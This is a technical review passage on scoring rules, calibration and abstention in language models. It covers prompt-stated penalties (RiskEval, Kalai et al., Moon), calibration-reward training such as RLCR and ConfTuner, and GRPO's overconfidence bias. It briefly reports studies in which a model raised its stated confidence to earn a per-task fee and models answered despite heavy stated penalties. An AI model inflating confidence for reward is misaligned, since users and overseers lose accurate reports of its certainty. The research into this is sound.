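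Researchers who need an exact probability can keep a complex rule but show participants less of it. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends a price list that is explained in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window and does not appear on the decision screen. Participants type in a number, and the program fills in the list. For details, the page cites *Belief Elicitation: A User's Guide*, a December 2025 handbook chapter by Healy and Greg Leo. Healy and Kagel also advise telling participants that reporting truthfully maximizes their expected earnings.

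Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this kind of solution, although their own no-information group did best. Economists introduced these incentives so that people would not have to take the experimenter's word that honesty pays. If reports are accurate only while participants can't see the incentives, the accuracy may come from the instruction to be accurate rather than from the incentives.

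Healy and Kagel's test of the linear rule supports this suspicion. They paid 60 more participants under this rule, which rewards exaggeration, without telling them which report was best. For the jar with 60% red marbles, an honest report gave a 52% chance of winning and a report of 100% gave 60%. Honesty therefore lowered the chance of winning by eight percentage points, far more than shading usually does under the binarized rule. Yet 90% of participants working alone reported 60%, and so did every pair. Healy and Kagel interpret this as an apparent aversion to lying and little sensitivity to incentives.

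People may become more sensitive to incentives with practice. According to Healy's survey, participants in Nelson and Bessler's study gave similar reports under the linear rule and a proper one at first, but their reports diverged in later rounds.

Incentive compatibility is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for truthful reports. People gave false reports under a rule that made honesty optimal, and honest reports under a rule that made it costly. Behavioral incentive compatibility depends on the rule, how the experimenter presents it and who the respondents are, so a result from one experiment may not carry over to another. Accurate reports under a payment rule are also weak evidence that the payment made them accurate. To show that it did, an experimenter has to vary what people know about the incentives, and none of these experiments clearly found that explaining the incentives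 made reports of known odds more accurate across all participants.

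## Do models respond to a scoring rule or a penalty written in the prompt?

Researchers can't pay a language model, so they describe a payoff in the prompt, such as 1 point for a right answer and minus 9 for a wrong one. A participant who won $8 in the Pittsburgh experiment could spend it, and the proofs behind the payment rule needed little more than the assumption that she wanted the prize. A model gains nothing from the points, which are only text in the prompt. Training to follow instructions may lead the model to act as if the points mattered. But if developers rewarded only correctness during training, they never penalized the model for guessing, whatever penalty a later prompt describes.

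In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add that researchers can't safely make assumptions about a model's preferences and can hardly give it a credible incentive. Incentive compatibility depends on assumptions about both, so the term doesn't easily apply to a prompt. Researchers can still test whether a model's behavior fits the stated payoffs.

### The confidence at which answering pays

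Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. For a model that believes its answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point, so the model should abstain even though it is probably right. A penalty of 0.1 puts the threshold at 9%, and a penalty of 100 puts it at 99%.

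In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe the same choice in terms of a reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 0.9 when the penalty *L* is 9. They want test designers to state such a rule beside each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalized.

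These payoffs are closely related to the Brier score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales them so that a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and abstention 0. Suppose that a model reports a confidence *q*, and a program draws *t* at random between 0 and 1 and submits the answer only if *t* is below *q*. The average payoff is

*q* − *q*²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the answer is right

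−*q*²/2 if the answer is wrong

This is the Brier loss with its sign reversed, apart from the factor of one half and a point for being right that does not depend on *q*. Scoring a stated confidence with the Brier rule is therefore like playing the answer-or-abstain game at every threshold at once.

### RiskEval

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such a threshold. In its framework, RiskEval, the prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold, offered 0 points for the reply "ABSTAIN", and asked for a best answer with a numeric confidence. The researchers varied only the penalty, from 0.1 to 100. They ran ten models on three sets of questions, including 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines.

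The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. An honest respondent would also keep the same confidence, because the penalty applies to the answer, and raising the penalty does not make the answer less likely to be right. But the models should have abstained more often as the penalty rose, and they hardly did. They kept answering even when the penalty was so high that answering was worthwhile only if they were nearly certain.

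Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold for the models, counting an answer only if its stated confidence was high enough. These results cover half of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. They divided each score by 1 + *L* to make scores comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
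|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The gains are large, but even with the threshold applied, all ten models score below 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The gains show that the models answered far too often, but they are weaker evidence that stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5-nano gained the most because its confidence was usually below the threshold, so the rule discarded nearly all of its answers. On grade-school mathematics, where it was underconfident, the rule slightly lowered its score, from 0.434 to 0.425 over all penalties.

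Results were almost the same when a second version of the prompt also told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This addresses the possible objection that the request to "provide your best answer" encouraged them to answer.

### Naming the threshold and naming the reply

Kalai and colleagues got a different result with larger models. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 short factual questions and stated the reward for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

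Kalai and colleagues named the threshold in their prompts, whereas RiskEval left models to derive it from the penalty. This difference may not explain why the results disagree, since Kalai and colleagues found similar scores in a small check that used penalties instead of rewards. The two studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

A model can also respond to changes in the stated threshold without applying it accurately. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that large models in Kumaran and colleagues' work abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

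Moon's own experiments separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the surrounding words. They use 12 versions of four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, and the wording from Kalai and colleagues. On 500 factual questions, the average abstention rates were:

| Text added to the question | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Rule with a 50% threshold | 24% |
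| Rule with a 75% threshold | 20% |
| Rule with a 90% threshold | 19% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", with no rule | 54% |
| The same line and a 50% threshold | 93% |
| The same line and a 75% threshold | 91% |
| The same line and a 90% threshold | 92% |

Telling the models how to abstain had a very large effect on how often they did so, while changing the threshold had almost none. Without that instruction, a stricter threshold led to slightly less abstention. Up to 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds. The model abstained on a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence in the answer can justify.

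If only one threshold had been tested, the jump from 20% to 91% could easily look like a careful response to the stakes. The rates above 90% left little room for a further rise, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Four other open models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% added at most 3.4 percentage points.

The models may not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of a real one. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, were better at comparing the stated probability with the threshold,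 scoring 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions, but how often they abstained still barely changed with the threshold when they had to judge their own answers.

Applying the threshold outside the model also has risks. Moon used questions with known answers to convert P(True), the probability that a model labels an answer "True", into an estimated chance that the answer is right. At a threshold of 50%, decisions based on this estimate scored better than the models' own decisions. But when the conversion was based on general trivia and then applied to questions about more obscure facts, it let through too many wrong answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than always abstaining.

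Rewards for abstaining seem to work better than penalties for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also asked for a confidence and listed principles such as humility and truthfulness. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions about obscure facts, compared with 97% without instructions. The announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of any part of the prompt.

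A model that calculated expected scores would respond the same way to a reward for abstaining and a penalty for wrong answers if both implied the same threshold. According to Moon, the models that Zong and colleagues tested were far more sensitive to the reward. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. This would fit a model that treats the reward as permission to abstain. Permission without a reward can have an even stronger effect. When Zong and colleagues asked models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

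### Announcing how the probability will be scored

In all these experiments, the payoff depended on whether the model answered. Yamin and colleagues instead told models that the stated probability itself would be scored. They described patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asked for the probability of a diagnosis. The study covered four diagnostic tasks with 200 cases each, and the researchers asked about every case five times.

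The plain prompt asked only for the probability. A second version said the estimate would be scored by squared error (the Brier rule), and a third said it would be scored by absolute error. A fourth mentioned no score but told the model to start from how common the condition is and update on the evidence. The table shows the typical difference from the plain prompt (the root mean square, which gives large differences more weight) next to the variation between repeats of the plain prompt. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

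| Model | Variation between repeats | Shift with squared error | Shift with absolute error | Shift with Bayesian instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about the squared-error score changed their reports about as much as asking the same question again. A small real effect is still possible, because if the shifts compare averages over five repeats, as the researchers' description suggests, chance alone would produce differences of only about 6 or 7 points for these models.

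The lack of a large shift could mean that the model ignored the announcement, or that it was already reporting honestly and had no reason to change its answer, since squared error rewards honest reports.

### When the prompt gives a reason to shade

Absolute error is more revealing because, like the linear score, it rewards exaggeration. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, moving each one to the nearer end of the scale would give a typical shift of 29 points. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted by 6 to 11 points, close to their ordinary variation, so they evidently did not exploit the rule much.

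Llama 4 Scout changed its reports by the same amount under both rules, even though one rewards honesty and the other exaggeration. The figures don't show the direction of the changes, but the model was probably reacting to the extra text rather than the incentive.

In *The Confidence Game*, by contrast, a fee described in the prompt did raise stated confidence. There it was obvious that sounding confident would be rewarded, whereas a model scored on absolute error has to work out for itself that an extreme report scores best. The prompt from Yamin and colleagues named the rule but did not show how each report would score, so we can't tell whether a model refused to exaggerate or never noticed that exaggerating would improve its score.

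The human experiments had a similar ambiguity. Most of Healy and Kagel's participants reported honestly under the linear rule, but nobody had told them that exaggerating paid better. In the Pittsburgh experiment, false reports were most common among participants who saw what each report would earn. None of the experiments with models displayed the payoff for every possible probability under a proper rule, so it is unknown whether models would make the same mistake.

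There also appear to be no published tests of scoring rules or penalties stated in the prompt on the frontier models of late 2026. Moon's experiments, from November 2026, cover only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The abstention results from Kalai and colleagues are a reason not to assume that larger models would also ignore a threshold.

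## What do models learn when they are trained on a scoring-rule reward?

Awarding points in training changes how a model responds afterwards, while describing points in a prompt only adds text to its input. Whether training changes the model's stated confidence depends on what the points are awarded for. A correctness-only reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so training never favours one number over another. In the correctness-only training by Damani and colleagues, the model did not write a confidence. The researchers got one afterwards by adding the start of a sentence about confidence to the model's output and letting it fill in the number.

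Before this training, the model's ECE was 0.53 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. With 40% of its answers right, this implies an average stated confidence of about 93%. The ECE fell to 0.37 after training only because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which was already close to the maximum.

### Scoring the confidence in an answer already given

One way to make the number count is to leave the answer alone and score only the confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had Llama 3 8B write an answer, which their program then treated as fixed text. In a second step the model wrote its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number counted towards the update. With *q* as the number divided by 10, the reward was the logarithmic score:

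log *q* if the answer is right

log(1 − *q*) if it is wrong

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Its derivative, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*, so this rule is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the program clips *q* to between 0.001 and 0.999.

This rule heavily penalizes wrong answers given with certainty. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 9 and 6.9 at a confidence of 10, while a right answer scores only 0.1 higher at 10 than at 9. Writing 10 therefore gives a higher expected reward than writing 9 only if the answer is more than 97.8% likely to be right. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 95%.

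On trivia questions, training reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The trained model's single stated confidence did better on both measures than agreement among ten samples from the untrained model, which had an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoided sampling confidence numbers one at a time. After the model has written its answer, their program reads the probability *w* that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier loss over these numbers:

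loss = Σ *wᵢ* (*y* − *i*/100)², summed over *i* from 0 to 100

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model would write 90 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4, and that answers like this one are right half the time. The expected squared error is 0.41 for writing 90 and 0.25 for writing 50, so training shifts probability from 90 to 50. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance.

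ConfTuner scores all 101 numbers at once on each example, so training takes little compute. It needed 2,000 examples and four minutes on four GPUs, whereas each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one GPU of the same type. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, ConfTuner lowered the ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 and raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74.

The team also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 across five sets of questions, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama can't see GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have learned which kinds of questions and answers tend to go wrong. A model could learn the same thing about its own answers, so good calibration after training is weak evidence that the model has gained access to its own belief.

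### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues wanted one round of training to improve both the answers and the confidence. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier loss from the correctness reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
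| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, its average reward is *p*², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward. This is not true of every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier loss, an honest model would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

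The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed one of the two essential passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, each containing its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An extra reward for following this format had the same weight as the calibration reward.

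They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions that came with both essential passages, and on six sets of questions unlike those in training. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, ECE | Unfamiliar sets, AUROC |
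|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training. A model with the same accuracy that reported 62% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to the right overall level, and a smaller part came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

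The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, while telling the correctness-only model to include one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, so developers can keep most of the calibration benefit with less than half the output.

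### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward by starting from the choice between answering and abstaining. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right is at least a threshold *t* set by the user.

The team first stated a random threshold *t* and the matching penalty in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests, and rewarded the model accordingly. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*). After 60 training steps, Qwen3-4B's abstentions hardly depended on the threshold, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. The team attributes this to noisy training, though the size of the penalties may also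 have contributed, since a wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% but 99 points at 99%.

Their second method removes the threshold *t* from the prompt. The model states a confidence *q*, and a program answers on its behalf if *q* is at least *t* and abstains otherwise. They also rescaled the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the same threshold but caps the penalty. Averaging over all thresholds again gives a Brier-type score, here 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, since 2*q* − *q*² equals 1 − (1 − *q*)².

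This average weights all thresholds equally. Other weightings produce other proper rules, and putting more weight near 0 and 100% produces a version of the logarithmic score. The rule is strictly proper only if every range of thresholds has some weight. If all the weight is on 50%, the reward depends only on whether the confidence is above or below 50%. Damani and colleagues tested a similar reward, which gave half a point for abstaining and did not score confidence. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, ten times that of RLCR.

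Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. A smoothed version of the ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after correctness-only training, and the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79. Accuracy was no lower (40% compared with 36%).

### What carries over to unfamiliar questions

ECE varied widely across the six sets of unfamiliar questions that Damani and colleagues used, averaging 0.21. The last column below shows the Brier score a model would get if it were as accurate as RLCR and stated that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

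| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, one fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
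| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The calibration errors on the two sets go in opposite directions. On the obscure facts, only 12% of the answers were right, so an ECE of 0.34 must come mostly from overconfidence. On everyday reasoning, 91% were right, so an ECE of 0.30 must come mostly from underconfidence. If all the errors within each set go in the same direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on the first set and 61% on the second, a difference of only about 15 points when accuracy differed by 79.

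The model seems to have learned a level of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it too little for other questions. On held-out questions with the same mix of missing passages as in training, it was right 44% of the time. Confidence that varies too little also explains why correctness-only training looks better on everyday reasoning. As Damani and colleagues point out, a model that always reports near-certainty will appear well calibrated wherever it is nearly always right.

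The last column is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions in advance. Even so, giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence would have matched or beaten RLCR on five of the six sets. A user who can check even a small sample of answers in a new field should probably use it to correct the general level of confidence.

The ability to rank answers carried over better. On the unfamiliar sets, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68, against 0.50 for correctness-only training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found something similar when they tested their trivia-trained model on CommonsenseQA. The AUROC rose from 0.54 before training to 0.64 after, while the ECE barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. On medical exam questions, both measures improved, with the ECE falling from 0.45 to 0.11.

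Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, where it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They describe this calibration error as comparable to that of much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini's error was 0.45, but Grok 4's was 0.31, and a model that stated 0% confidence every time would have had an error of about 0.06. Wu and colleagues also conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The higher AUROC supports this, but the remaining error does not, because a model with that skill would have reported low confidence on almost every question.

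Training a model to state its confidence may still transfer better than training a separate estimator on its answers or internal activity. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe that had a slightly lower ECE than the model's stated confidence on trivia (0.019 against 0.023) but a higher one on the medical questions (0.21 against 0.11). Wu and colleagues compared stated confidence with the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward. The critic was much better calibrated on the hard mathematics problems (0.06 against 0.18) and much worse on SimpleQA (0.67 against 0.46), although it ranked the SimpleQA answers slightly better.

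These three teams trained models with three to nine billion parameters, mostly on one kind of question at a time. Damani and colleagues expect more varied training questions to help but did not test this.

### Habits from before the training

The same reward gives different results in different models. Under RLCR, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. After training with ConfTuner, the ECE on the same questions was 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B, down from 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B before training.

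Part of the reason may be how rarely a model uses low numbers to begin with. In ConfTuner, each training step changes the score behind a confidence number *i* in proportion to

*wᵢ* × (average squared error − squared error of *i*)

If the model gives "30" a probability of one in a million, this product is tiny even if 30 would have scored well. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because a program can only reward a number that the model writes. Models often start with almost all their probability on a few high numbers, so training with a proper scoring rule can take a long time to move them to the right ones.

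None of the teams tested this explanation, and their models differ in other ways. Training can evidently overcome the habit, since Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.03 under RLCR. That run started from the base version, which has had no chat training, and used ten times as many questions as ConfTuner, with 32 responses to each.

Earlier correctness-only training may also make it harder for a model to learn to report its confidence well. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained only for correctness, then trained only its analysis and confidence on the Brier score. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when RLCR trained everything together from the start. Its confidence roughly matched how often it was right, but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. They suggest that the first round of training had left too little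 variety in the model's responses.

Experiments on forecasting separate such habits from the use of evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from a prediction market. The model searched the news at several dates before each event was settled and gave a probability for every possible outcome, which the training scored with the Brier rule. On later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (With several outcomes, the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it can be as high as 2.)

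When the team then gave the trained and untrained models identical articles, the trained model's score was better by 0.06. With no articles, it was still better by 0.035, so more than half of the improvement in reporting did not depend on reading the evidence. The model may have learned to make fewer extreme forecasts, or learned how often events of this kind happen.

### Confidence in several answers

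RLCR scores one answer at a time, so nothing in the reward keeps a model's confidence in competing answers from totaling more than 100%, even though only one can be right. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar questions, though less so than after training on correctness alone. AlphaBet avoids the problem by requiring probabilities for all outcomes at once, which is possible only when someone has listed them in advance.

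When a question has many right answers, each answer needs its own confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama to list every answer it knew and give a confidence for each. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.08 in one comparison and to 0.11 in another. A model trained only on questions with single answers reached 0.18 on the same task, so much of what it had learned carried over.

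Long solutions raise a further difficulty because the training data usually show only whether the final result was right. Wu and colleagues had their model state a confidence for each step and tried two ways of combining these into one number to score. Multiplying them lets the model overstate its confidence in a wrong step. For example, ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be a good estimate for the whole solution even if one of the steps is wrong. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model can only report 11% overall by giving that confidence to a particular step. Training with the lowest confidence made the model better at identifying wrong steps, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 for the untrained model.

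### How the optimizer can bend a proper rule

A proper rule guarantees that honesty has the best expected reward, but a training algorithm may not use the reward as it stands. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

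Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the average reward when computing the advantage does not harm calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards pushes a model towards overconfidence when it predicts uncertain events.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the responses in a group forecast 60% while the other half forecast 80%. Both are ten points off, so a proper rule should favour neither. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.16 for the lower forecast and −0.04 for the higher one. The average is −0.10, which gives the higher forecast an advantage of 0.06 before the division. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.64, and the higher forecast has an advantage of −0.14. Over many such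 events, its average advantage is

0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0

The standard deviation is 0.06 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Dividing by it turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, and the average becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

so training now favours 80%. The division has removed the information that the higher forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, and honesty is optimal under a proper rule only because of that difference. The same thing happens when one of the forecasts is exactly right:

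| Forecasts in the group (true chance 70%) | Average advantage of the higher forecast, no division | Average advantage of the higher forecast, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 0 | +0.4 |
| 70% and 90% | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of outcomes. In large groups, GRPO trains the model towards a distorted target in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the forecasts cluster closely around 70%, the spreads under the Brier rule are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, and the target is

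(0.7 / 0.3) / (0.7 / 0.3 + 0.3 / 0.7) = 84%

Once the forecasts reach 84%, the spreads have changed and the target is 93%. The target then becomes 97%, and the forecasts keep moving towards certainty as it rises. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this drift in a simulation with 20 categories of events, each with its own true probability. GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available, and the ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Both the simulation and the gene task used the logarithmic score, but they calculated that the same bias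 also arises with the Brier score.

The bias arises when every response in a group is scored against the same outcome, as forecasts of a single event are. Responses to a factual question can give different answers, some right and some wrong, so the argument doesn't apply directly. But it does apply whenever the model gives the same answer in every response, which is common when the model is confident.

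RLCR and AlphaBet use GRPO without the division, and Rewarding Doubt and the main version of Wu and colleagues' method use a different algorithm that has no such step, so none of their results show what the same rewards would do under standard GRPO. Checking accuracy would not reveal the problem. In the gene experiment, accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made their model's probabilities worse but left the accuracy of its top choice about the same.

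## Are token probabilities and repeated samples harder to distort than stated numbers?

A model can state a higher confidence without changing its answer, as the model did when it earned a fee for each task the user handed over. Token probabilities and agreement between samples are harder to distort this way because the model doesn't report a separate confidence that it could distort. To lower its agreement, a model would sometimes have to give an answer it rates as worse, which would make it less accurate. But it can raise agreement without losing accuracy by always giving the answer it rates best, and training that rewards correct answers pushes it to do so.

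### Log loss as a scoring rule for text

Before that training, a model learns to predict text. At each position its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is the logarithmic score with many possible outcomes. If the possible tokens occur with frequencies *f*₁, *f*₂, … and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, the average loss is

−Σ *fᵢ* log *pᵢ* = −Σ *fᵢ* log *fᵢ* + Σ *fᵢ* log(*fᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

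The model can't change the term −Σ *fᵢ* log *fᵢ*. The other term is zero when every *pᵢ* equals *fᵢ* and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its loss by giving each token its actual frequency. In this sense, pretraining elicits a forecast under a proper scoring rule at every token. But the forecast is of the text, and it is a good forecast of the truth only where the text is mostly right. If two thirds of writers repeat a misconception, an accurate forecast of the text gives it a probability of two thirds.

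The rule scores tokens, but users care about meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how calibration could carry over from one to the other. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of that meaning until they total 60% would reduce the average loss by 0.023. The team proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments, but only if the model can predict, before writing its first token, how its answers will be distributed.

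One study sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and measured how often they agreed in meaning. It included more than 650 tests on trivia, obscure facts and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, including models with under a billion parameters.

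### How a 60% belief becomes 100% agreement

Most people use models that have had further training, and a correctness-only reward does not preserve this calibration. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. Let *p* now be the probability with which the model answers A. Its average reward is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

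which keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. Answering A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and always answering A earns 0.6. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, make the same point for any number of options: the reward is largest when all the probability is on one of them.

This formula is the linear score, an improper scoring rule that rewards exaggeration. Correctness-only training applies this rule to the probabilities of a model's answers but ignores the confidence the model writes. In this respect, it distorts token probability and sampling agreement more directly than it distorts stated confidence.

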